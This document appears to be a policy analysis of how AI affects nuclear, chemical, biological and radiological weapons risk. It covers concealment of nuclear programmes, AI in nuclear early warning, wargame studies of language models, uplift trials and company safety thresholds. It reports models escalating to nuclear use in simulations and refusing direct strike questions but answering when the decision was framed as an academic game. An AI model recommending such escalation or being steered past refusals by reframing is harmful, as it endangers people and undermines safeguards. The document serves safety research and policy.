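For states that could make their own fissile material, much of the difficulty is doing so unnoticed. A government can develop civilian nuclear technology while putting off the decision to build a weapon, pursue a weapon in secret, or race openly to build one. Secrecy becomes more attractive as the chance of discovery falls.

AI could help both a state hiding a nuclear weapons programme and the inspectors trying to find it. It might let the programme manage with fewer specialists and smaller facilities. It can also help inspectors search satellite images and spot suspicious patterns in trade records. The organisation that monitors the world for nuclear tests already uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

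Allison and Herzog worry that methods of hiding nuclear programmes will improve faster than methods of detecting them. Companies improve general-purpose AI continually, whereas governments have tended to wait for a crisis before strengthening inspections. For example, inspectors gained broader powers after the 1991 discovery of a large Iraqi programme that they had mostly missed.

To explore this race, Allison and Herzog give states a score for hiding a programme, which starts at 20, and inspectors a score for detecting one, which starts at 50. The hiding score rises along a curve that eventually flattens, and the detection score rises in steps. States start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. The chance of detection depends on the gap, which is the hiding score minus the detection score:

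*Chance of detection = 10% + 90% ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))*

Inspectors have a 98% chance of finding the programme if detection is ten points ahead, and a 12% chance if hiding is ten points ahead. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, with and without large early investments in detection.

| How fast the hiding score first grows | Usual improvements in detection | Large early investment |
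|---|---|---|
| Doubles in about three years | 0.17 | Close to 0 |
| Doubles in about two years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Doubles in seven months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The chance of detection falls so steeply that the table's figures depend almost entirely on when hiding overtakes detection. In the slowest case, this happens after 6.3 years, which leaves 3.7 years. At 0.05 attempts a year, with nine in ten undetected, that gives the table's figure of 0.17. In the fastest case, it happens after about 13 months, and the extra investment delays it by only four months.

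These dates come from assumptions. Nobody has measured the starting scores, and Allison and Herzog borrow the growth rates from other trends, such as the spread of 3D printing and general progress in AI. They describe the model as a way to structure thinking, not a prediction. They check the rate of attempts against four secret programmes that came to light after 1991, but this leaves out any undiscovered programmes, so the true rate could be higher.

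The model's results also depend heavily on states' motives. If a large lead for hiding prompts more states to try, making attempts up to four times as frequent, undetected attempts in the fastest case rise from 0.40 to 1.44. The model leaves out the alliances and rivalries that would shape states' decisions to try.

Some doubt that AI will help hidden programmes this much. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Montgomery, who argues that states often struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear work. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already so common that most states will have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison is only partly convincing, because hobbyists cannot buy an enrichment plant the way they can buy drone parts.

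In the model, if AI makes hiding a weapons program easier only gradually, early investment in detection could prevent most of the added risk. If the change is very fast, governments would have to rely more on controlling the technology and on reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

### How AI enters decisions to use nuclear weapons

AI could affect the use of existing nuclear weapons at several points before a leader decides whether to use them. Early-warning systems use satellites and radar to look for missile launches, and AI could help sort real launches from other signals. It can also search images and intercepted messages for targets. Decision-support software can summarise intelligence, predict an opponent's next move and suggest responses.

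Machine learning is difficult to use for early warning because there is no record of a real nuclear missile attack to train on. Developers have to use test launches and simulations, which may not resemble a real attack. Real attacks are also so rare that even accurate software would raise mostly false alarms, as with the warning signs of chemical misuse.

People have caught such errors before. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. The report might have been harder to doubt if the system had also produced a confident written explanation.

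AI could also give commanders less time to question whether a warning is real. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, so they already have only minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide how to respond. Armed forces want AI partly for its speed. Reinhold and colleagues describe a US Army project that aims to cut the time between spotting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. That project concerns conventional weapons, but a conventional war fought at that speed could leave nuclear commanders less time to interpret an attack on one of their radars. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also warns that AI may shorten the time available to respond and make failures harder to correct.

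A third danger is that AI could make hidden forces easier to find. Nuclear-armed states put missiles on submarines and trucks so that some would survive a surprise attack. If AI could locate these missiles by combining satellite images with other data, a state might fear losing them and feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. The fear alone could create that pressure, even if the AI did not work. Better detection can reduce one nuclear risk and increase another, because the methods that reveal a secret enrichment plant might also reveal a missile launcher.

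Nuclear-armed states keep most details of how they use AI with nuclear weapons secret, so outsiders know little about which AI systems are in use and even less about their error rates.

### How often do language models choose nuclear weapons?

Because real evidence is so scarce, researchers have run simulations in which language models govern imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each run a country for 14 simulated days. Each day, the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear action. Nuclear actions made up about 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% of those chosen by a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and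 avoid harm.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found far more nuclear use. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides moved at the same time, announcing an intention and then choosing an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

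At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of them the accident rule had escalated a model's less extreme choice. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for a single recommendation in each of 76 crises. The models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. They recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. A Washington research institute and Scale AI carried out the work jointly. Rivera and colleagues list Scale AI among the companies developing military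 decision systems for the US government.

| Experiment | What the figure counts | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Share of all actions | 0% to 0.2%, or about 7% for the model without the usual training |
| Payne | Share of games with any tactical nuclear use | 95% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Share of answers | Under 2% |

The results differ partly because the studies count different things. In Rivera and colleagues' peaceful starting scenario, 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but the eight countries took so many actions that this amounts to about 1.2 nuclear actions per game. In Payne's study, an average game had about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each had a 2% chance of being nuclear, nearly half of such games would include nuclear use.

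The choice of model does not explain the large gap that remains between half and 95%. Both recent experiments included GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's experiment but almost never recommended nuclear use in the one by Jensen and colleagues. The rules probably account for most of the difference. Payne's games had winners and losers, and a model that threatened or attacked its opponent then faced the opponent's response. Some instructions also encouraged risk-taking, for example by warning that an opportunity might not come again.

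### What changes a model's choice

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of Payne's games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Even so, a test without time pressure could have made the model look much safer than it was.

The advice models give also depends on which country they are advising. Jensen and colleagues gave models identical crises and changed only the name of the state. Models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers for North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, since some states do rely more on nuclear threats.

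Even the language of the question can change a model's advice on using nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a fictional conflict and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, the main result was that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

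Models often give different answers when the same question is repeated. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. A commander who asked only once would not know that the model might switch between nuclear and non-nuclear options if asked again.

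In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) see this sensitivity as a reason for optimism. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model that had little safety training. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and ended its nuclear attacks. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature.

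Their results show that careful users can make a model more restrained, at least in this game. But if fifty words can do that, other words can presumably make a model more aggressive, and staff in a crisis may not choose their words carefully. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the more restrained countries achieved their goals. A model that always gave way would score well on restraint but would be a poor adviser to a country under attack.

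### What can a simulated crisis prove?

To judge whether a model is unusually aggressive, researchers need to know what people would do in the same situation. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched the teams on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models resembled people less. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the models' choices.

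Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. Payne's 95% is striking given that no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but it may be less striking compared with results from people playing the same game, who would also know that nobody will die.

These experiments can disprove the claim that language models are always cautious and can show that a model's advice is unstable, but researchers cannot use them to estimate the chance of a nuclear war. The tested models act alone or answer one question, whereas software used by a real adviser would have its own instructions and secret data, and officials would discuss its advice. The results also apply only to the versions tested, all of which are older than the leading models of late 2026.

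The high rate of nuclear threats in the experiment by Jensen and colleagues may be the result most relevant to real decisions. It could matter even if no model controls a weapon, because officials may come to see a nuclear threat as more normal if software regularly lists it among the reasonable options. Rivera and colleagues add that busy officials might approve a model's suggestions with so little thought that the model in effect makes the decision.

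### Could better information steady a crisis?

AI might also make nuclear war less likely. Leaders may be most tempted to fire early when they are unsure what is happening and fear losing their weapons if they wait. A system that quickly identified a false alarm would give them more time. One that kept communications working during an attack would make them less afraid of losing the ability to respond.

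In a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, Hruby considers decision support and better communications relatively low-risk and likely to be stabilising, though she calls for more research. But she says states should avoid automated retaliation, in which a machine would launch weapons without a human decision.

Payne's accident rule illustrates why information could help. Only the side that had the accident knew its move was unintended, and its opponent had to guess. A reliable way to tell an accident from an attack would benefit both sides. But a country can become frightened if its rival learns where it keeps its missiles.

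The case for using AI is strongest where it rules out false alarms or helps rivals communicate. That case depends on the AI being reliable in situations that almost never occur. Governments could test that reliability by running new software on their records of past false alarms, but outsiders cannot see those records.

### What the United States and China said

In November 2026 President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at a meeting in Shenzhen. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America reported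 that November that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

Without a text, it is unclear what either government has promised. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent referring to military decisions made by "SI", short for superintelligence. That wording could exclude the ordinary software that armed forces use today. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. A narrower but clearer statement came in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in writing.

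Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said in some form that humans will keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. These promises address automated launch, the use of AI that worries Hruby most. They do much less about false warnings, shorter deadlines or bad advice, because these can lead to disaster even when a human makes the final decision.

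Even a written promise would be difficult to check. An inspector can count missiles, but software is easy to copy, hide and change. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no method yet exists for verifying whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### Why uplift does not measure this risk

Uplift, meaning how much AI improves someone's ability to do a task, is a reasonable measure of danger when that person is trying to build a weapon. It is less reliable in a nuclear crisis, where the officers reading a warning are trying to prevent a disaster, because AI that makes them better at their work can still increase the danger.

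Suppose officers mistake two ambiguous warnings a year for attacks. A second team checks their work and catches 99% of the mistakes, so 0.02 false warnings a year reach the country's leader. AI then cuts the officers' mistakes to 0.5 a year, which an uplift test would record as a large improvement. But the second team now has less time and trusts the software, so it catches only 90% of the mistakes. The number of false warnings reaching the leader rises to 0.05 a year, two and a half times as many as before.

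A better test would examine the whole chain of people and software. Researchers could run exercises containing false warnings, with and without AI, and record how many warnings go undetected, how long each decision takes and how often people overrule bad advice. Academics could do this with volunteers and invented data, while governments could use real officers and equipment. Jensen and colleagues include studies of how people and models work together in their list of research still to be done.

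## What have studies covering all the domains found?

Most studies of AI and weapons cover a single field. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier tests of whether AI helps people with weapons-related work, nine of them wholly or mainly about biology. Results for different weapons therefore tend to come from different tasks, people and AI models.

Two studies avoid part of this problem by each applying one method to several fields. Bajema and Zarka surveyed experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons for their Vienna study. The experts expected AI to help skilled people more than novices in all three fields. The written trial by Gupta and colleagues, which Amazon ran with the assessment firm Nemesys Insights, covered all four CBRN fields. AI gave non-experts a clear advantage only for radiological weapons.

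### The Vienna survey

Bajema and Zarka's team spent a year on the study. They read the literature, interviewed specialists and ran the survey, then held a workshop where experts discussed the findings and possible developments. The survey's roughly 150 questions covered every development stage, operational planning and disinformation. Respondents answered some questions by rating a statement on a scale and others by writing comments. They saw the sections that matched their expertise and interests, and could skip questions.

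Most core questions had 20 to 42 respondents on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. They worked in government, universities and companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries.

They broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it speeds up people who already have skill and money more than it makes novices capable. Who gains most differs somewhat by field. In biology, state programmes and scientists who know little about weaponisation gain most, and in chemistry, people with some training in the subject do. In the nuclear field, countries seeking their first weapon gain more than states with mature arsenals.

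| Stage | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Helps with simulation and component design if good data exist | Strongest effect, especially on protein design and searching the literature | Strong agreement that AI helps predict toxicity and design molecules |
| Acquisition | Cannot supply fissile material | Helps people work out what they need, though suppliers' checks limit this | Among the stages where AI helps most, though large quantities remain hard to get |
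| Production | Small gains, mainly for non-nuclear parts | Automation helps, mainly for well-funded actors | Improves processes, but skilled people are still needed |
| Weaponisation | Can improve designs and simulations | Little help, partly because relevant data are scarce | Some help with design, but hands-on expertise is still needed |
| Delivery | Can improve missile guidance and targeting | Helps with planning, but living agents are unpredictable | Helps with planning and with designing equipment |

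Respondents saw disinformation and help with operational planning as the most immediate risks in all three fields. AI can help someone spread a false report of an outbreak without weakening any of the barriers in the table, because the person needs no pathogen. Uplift trials do not measure the harm this kind of disinformation causes.

Bajema and Zarka report that survey respondents saw automation as a major help in scaling up biological production, but their list of trends describes AI's impact at that stage as limited. The trends came from a separate discussion among experts, which may explain the difference.

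### How well the survey compares the fields

Different people answered the survey for each field, so a difference between fields may only reflect how specialists use words. Suppose a biologist and a nuclear engineer both expect AI to shorten a project by a fifth. The biologist, who is used to rapid change, might call that modest, while the engineer might call it large.

Asking every expert about all three fields would remove this problem, but few people know all three well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. As a compromise, participants could rate their overall concern about risks outside their expertise, but answered the more detailed questions only about subjects they knew. Another option is to have all the specialists first rate the same few invented cases, which would show whether one group tends to give higher ratings.

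The Vienna samples are also small. If 60% of 17 chemistry respondents agreed with a statement, the margin of error would be about 23 percentage points, and with 53 biology respondents it would still be about 13. Bajema and Zarka mostly report the answers in words such as "most" and "a majority", which could mean 11 people out of 20 or 38 out of 42, so readers can't tell whether agreement was stronger in one field than in another.

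The team chose people who advise or support governments because little hard evidence exists. Such people may know about secret programmes, but they may also share assumptions with the officials they advise. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the work, and few respondents came from countries outside the US alliance system. A different panel might have reached different conclusions. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) notes that experts reasonably disagree about which CBRN risks deserve priority, and recommends talking to people from many specialities.

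The answers also reflect the models of 2025 or earlier, and a single survey cannot show how experts' views change over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly about AI. A similar panel on weapons would show whether specialists change their views as models improve.

Later experiments give the survey's main conclusion some support, but more for practical work than for knowledge. As the experts would have predicted, AI did not help more people finish the core tasks in the large laboratory trial with beginners. However, AI did act as an equaliser on written virology questions, where novices using it scored slightly higher than specialists without it.

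AI companies have not relied on that conclusion. Anthropic, for example, took precautions with Claude Opus 4 because it was concerned about people with only basic scientific training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as unsettled whether AI mainly helps experts or novices.

### How the Amazon trial worked

Amazon's trial tested roughly the kind of people Anthropic was worried about. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, over 2,000 registered, and 527 usable "red teams" (people who play the attacker in a security exercise) resulted. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, the organisers chose people with some relevant education but no real expertise. They excluded complete beginners, who would struggle to act on a model's advice, and skilled people, who might not need it.

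The organisers divided participants in each field into three groups:

- One group wrote a plan without AI on the first day, then spent four hours on a second day revising it with AI.
- A second group wrote a plan without AI and did not revise it.
- A third group had AI from the start.

Participants had six hours for the first day's plan and could use the internet. Comparing the second and third groups shows whether AI helps people write a plan from scratch. Comparing the first group's plans before and after revision is meant to show whether AI helps people improve an existing plan.

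Technical experts and security specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Staff first removed remarks that would have given this away.

A gain counted as material uplift only if it appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans, was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and equaled at least 10% of the scale. That minimum was one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or ten percentage points on an estimated chance of success.

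Three further criteria applied only to plans made with AI. Experts had to rate at least 10% of these plans as containing expert-level instruction. The model had to give practical scientific instructions in at least 70% of cases, and the experts' estimates of success had to exceed a threshold based on past incidents.

### The results by field

| Field | Met the uplift rule | Rated expert level | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
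|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | Not assessed |

The last three columns describe plans made with AI. Each estimated chance is the lower of two averages, one from the technical experts and one from the security specialists. For nuclear weapons, "delivery" means getting smuggled material to its destination.

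Only the radiological plans met the uplift rule, and they also met all the other criteria. AI mainly improved the science in plans written from scratch. In chemistry, AI did not improve the science, but revised plans were better on operational matters such as avoiding arrest. Neither biology nor the nuclear exercise showed material uplift, and Gupta and colleagues judged biology the least concerning of the four domains.

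The expert-level ratings do not measure uplift, because the trial has no matching figure for plans made without AI. Chemical and radiological plans got almost the same rating, yet AI produced a material gain in only one of the two fields. The criterion for practical instructions is even less informative, because a computer program just looked for words such as "procedure" alongside words such as "gram". In every field, 96% to 98% of cases passed. Participants held about 19 conversations with the model for each plan, so few were likely to fail.

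After the trial, Amazon trained the model further and strengthened its filters, concentrating on the radiological problem. In a retest using the same criteria, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. That is the right sequence for a company deciding whether to release a model. But the retest measured the model together with its new safeguards, so it provides little evidence of how much help the model could give without them.

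*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Amazon report, very probably describes the same trial. It describes a study by Nemesys Insights that also found a meaningful gain only for radiological weapons, and Gupta and Mohanty, who are listed first on the trial paper, also co-wrote the Amazon report. If it is the same trial, the model was Nova 2.0 Lite.

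### Figures that do not match

Krishna and colleagues report nearly 800 participants, not 527. Discarded plans, or teams with more than one member, could explain the gap. The group sizes in the trial paper also add up to 531 rather than 527.

Gupta and colleagues count 67 graders but list 46 technical experts and 32 security specialists, a total of 78. The totals match if 11 people graded both the radiological and the nuclear plans, which is plausible because, according to the paper, those two panels largely overlapped.

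These discrepancies do not affect the results, but others concern the verdict. Under the trial's rules, a model provides uplift if it exceeds every criterion, and the radiological plans exceeded them all. Yet Krishna and colleagues report that the model stayed below Amazon's overall CBRN threshold. Both statements could be true if Amazon's threshold requires more than the trial's criteria, but neither paper explains this.

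It is also unclear how consistently AI helped with radiological plans. The rule requires a gain in both new and revised plans, but both the recommendations to Amazon and the discussion of the results stress only the new ones. For chemistry, revised plans showed operational uplift according to one passage, but according to another the gain only approached the threshold, which fits the final verdict better.

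### Can the four results be compared?

The nuclear result can't be ranked with the others, because that exercise tested only the smuggling of material. The imaginary attacker had ten times the budget of those in the other fields, and the organisers set no minimum education, because ordinary physics courses teach little about smuggling. A finding that AI did not help with this task is not evidence of whether it could help a state's engineers.

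The other three exercises were more alike. Each had a lone attacker with the same budget and a target of about 100 victims at a public event. But a victim meant someone injured in the chemical exercise, someone seriously infected in the biological one, and someone exposed to dangerous radiation in the radiological one. Exposing people is easier than making them ill, so the radiological attacker had the easiest goal. Each exercise also covered only one agent, and another agent might have given a different result.

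The comparison is even harder because, as in the Vienna survey, mostly different technical experts judged each field. They put the chance of delivery at 11% for chemical plans, 7% for biological plans and 23% for radiological plans. The security specialists, who generally graded plans in several fields, saw almost no difference, giving 23%, 25% and 25%.

The security specialists' estimates for mass casualties were also close together, at 19% for chemical plans, about 20% for biological plans and 21% for radiological plans. The gaps in the results table therefore come almost entirely from the technical experts. Those experts may have noticed scientific obstacles that the security specialists missed, or the biologists may have been stricter than the other technical experts. To find out, the organisers could have asked some technical experts to grade plans from a neighbouring field.

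Strict grading matters less for uplift, because the same panel judged plans made with and without AI. But the required ten-point gain was harder to reach in fields where success was unlikely. Technical experts gave biological plans made with AI an average 7% chance of delivery, so even if plans made without AI had scored zero, the gain would have been only seven points. AI could have doubled or tripled the chance of delivery without meeting the requirement. Biological plans could still have met it on other measures, such as accuracy.

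The thresholds for success raise a similar problem. They were based on sparse records of past plots, which put the threshold for delivery at 55% for chemical weapons but only 7% for radiological ones. If these two thresholds had been swapped, the AI-assisted chemical plans would have passed and the radiological plans would have failed.

The radiological result would hold even with a somewhat higher threshold. With only three uses in 42 plots, the true historical rate could be almost 20%, but the plans' 23% would still exceed it. The radiological plans also had the highest estimates of the three attack exercises in absolute terms. But a high estimate for plans made with AI is not evidence that AI raised the estimate.

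Nobody carried out the plans, and the chemical estimates suggest that the graders may have overestimated how likely the plans were to succeed. The technical experts gave delivery and mass casualties the same 11% chance, which implies that nearly every chemical attack that went ahead would cause mass casualties. Historically, only about one in twenty uses of chemical weapons has done so.

### Time, chance and the missing group

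The test of revised plans lacks a proper comparison because only people with AI came back for a second day and spent four more hours on their plans. Most people improve their work when they return to it after a break, so the operational gain in chemistry may be due to AI, to the extra time or to both. A fourth group that revised its plans without AI would have separated the two effects.

The test of plans written from scratch is stronger because both groups had the same amount of time, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Checking many measures increases the risk that one will look significant by chance, so the researchers used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. The correction reduces that risk but also hides some real effects.

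Suppose AI raises the average mark by one point out of ten, the smallest gain the trial counted, and individual marks typically vary by two points around the average. With 45 people in each group, a single test would detect the gain about 66% of the time. If the researchers corrected for 20 tests, that would fall to about 26%. To count, the gain also had to appear in the revised plans, which further lowers the chance that a real gain would pass.

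The radiological group with AI was the smallest of the four, with 35 people, but its result still passed, so the gain in new radiological plans is the trial's most credible finding. The negative results are weaker. They make a very large benefit in the other fields unlikely for this model and these tasks, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one, so the gains in different fields may differ less than the pass-or-fail results suggest. Gupta and colleagues recommend investigating why the model made the science more reliable in chemical and biological plans as well as radiological ones.

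### Why biology came last

Many specialists regard biology as the field most exposed to AI, yet it showed the least uplift in this trial. Safeguards may partly explain this. Krishna and colleagues interpret the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as confirmation that Amazon's existing safety systems work, which implies that those systems were active during the test. If they were stronger for biological than for radiological weapons, the ranking would partly reflect where Amazon had concentrated its protection.

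Amazon had examined biology earlier. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Nemesys Insights asked an older model 120 questions about biology or related delivery systems. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts thought it should definitely have refused. Graders gave the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons. This result would have given Amazon good reason to strengthen its biological safeguards before the next model.

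An older Anthropic trial illustrates that safeguards can affect how much a model helps. The *Claude 3 Model Card* describes an experiment in which people answered harmful biological questions with internet search alone, with a Claude model that had safeguards, or with one that did not. People using the model without safeguards were slightly more accurate and took less time. Those using the model with safeguards did no better than the internet group.

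That trial may be the 2024 Anthropic trial, with three groups and 30 experts, that Gupta and colleagues list as the only earlier study of mixed CBRN fields. The descriptions don't quite match, since Gupta and colleagues list the result as no significant uplift and Anthropic mentions only biology. Either way, the models tested are now far out of date.

Safeguards probably do not fully explain Amazon's results. In 96% of the biological cases, about the same share as in the other fields, the model gave at least some instructions that the word-matching program counted as practical and scientific. The model therefore cannot have refused everything, although the program would also have counted harmless instructions.

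Another explanation is that the model was relatively weak in biology. Krishna and colleagues report that Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, half the score of Claude Mythos 5.1. A stronger model might change both the order of the fields and the size of the gains. Multiple-choice scores don't explain the order, though. Nova 2.0 Lite answered about 82% of questions on hazardous biology correctly and 71% on hazardous chemistry, yet experts rated far fewer of its biological plans than its chemical ones as expert level. Either knowing the answers helped little with planning, or the biologists had higher standards than the chemists.

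Amazon's trial left out skilled people, including those the Vienna respondents expected to gain most from AI, such as scientists who know little about weaponisation. It also tested only one general-purpose model and none of the specialised tools that worry many biologists. The trial therefore cannot confirm or refute the Vienna study's main conclusion. The Vienna study also left out radiological weapons, the only field in which Amazon found material uplift.

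The largest difference is in what people mean by "most exposed". Amazon's trial measured how much AI improved plans to harm about 100 people. Concern over biology is mostly about epidemics, which could harm millions, and the biological exercise did not include one. If AI added ten percentage points to the chance that a radiological attack would harm 100 people, it would add ten expected victims per attempt. If it added only a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of an epidemic that harmed a million, it would add 100 expected victims per attempt. No trial with 45 people in each group could detect an effect as small as the second.

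## Does the attention given to biology reflect the risk?

AI companies and governments have decided which weapons to guard against without waiting for better trials. They test most for biological weapons and usually cover chemical weapons with the same safeguards. Several companies have no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons. The danger of a pandemic may justify these priorities, but they could also come from a fixation on one frightening scenario, or from biology being the easiest field to test.

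### What AI companies watch for

Most leading AI companies have a safety policy that defines thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. Four of the most detailed are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

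| Company | Weapons named | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Replaces rare experts in creating novel weapons |
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the biological work itself |
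| Google DeepMind | All four CBRN fields | Material risk of attacks with significant harm | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Chemical, biological | Helps less skilled people with known medium-impact weapons | Helps skilled groups with high-impact weapons, including novel biological ones |
| Amazon | All four CBRN fields | None | Material uplift beyond public research and existing tools |

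Anthropic and OpenAI used to name all four fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). OpenAI's first framework tracked CBRN threats as a single category. Anthropic added a CBRN threshold in March 2025 for substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy has no such threshold. Its closest equivalent concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates, and covers only chemical and biological weapons.

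The level of harm that companies use to define serious risks also favours biology. Anthropic's higher threshold mainly concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It includes chemical weapons, but few chemical attacks could do that much damage because poisons do not spread from person to person. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The number of deaths in the Tokyo subway attack alone would fall far short of that level.

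Google DeepMind's lower threshold, which it added in April 2026, is an exception because it covers attacks that would cause "significant but not severe harm". But it applies to all four fields at once, and the company does not explain how much evidence it needs from each. A model could stay below the threshold in the company's biological tests while giving dangerous help in a field with fewer tests.

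### Why OpenAI does not track nuclear risk

In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a "research category", which covers abilities it wants to study further before setting a threshold. To qualify for full tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused the harm with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

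OpenAI says that the expertise needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, that physical barriers such as the difficulty of getting fissile material are high, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The company still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building these weapons, and tests whether they do.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, keeps this arrangement. It covers all four CBRN fields, but its levels for classifying models mention only biological and chemical threats. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, though for cybersecurity reasons (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds to a new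 model.

Meta has a similar requirement and includes a risk only if its staff can define a scenario to simulate. Such rules have a practical purpose, since a threshold that nobody can measure will never trigger a safeguard. But they give uncertainty opposite effects in different fields. OpenAI adds safeguards if it cannot rule out that a model is dangerous in biology, but sets no threshold in the nuclear field if it cannot measure the danger.

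OpenAI's reasons are also much weaker for radiological weapons, which need no fissile material or nuclear design. Amazon tested radiological planning with a written exercise, and radiological weapons were the only field in which its model gave material uplift.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company had shown that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Their tests had become too easy for the models, so the results could no longer show that the models were safe.

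Such tests are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. As models improved, the companies lost their main evidence of safety, but the test results didn't prove that the models were dangerous. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had.

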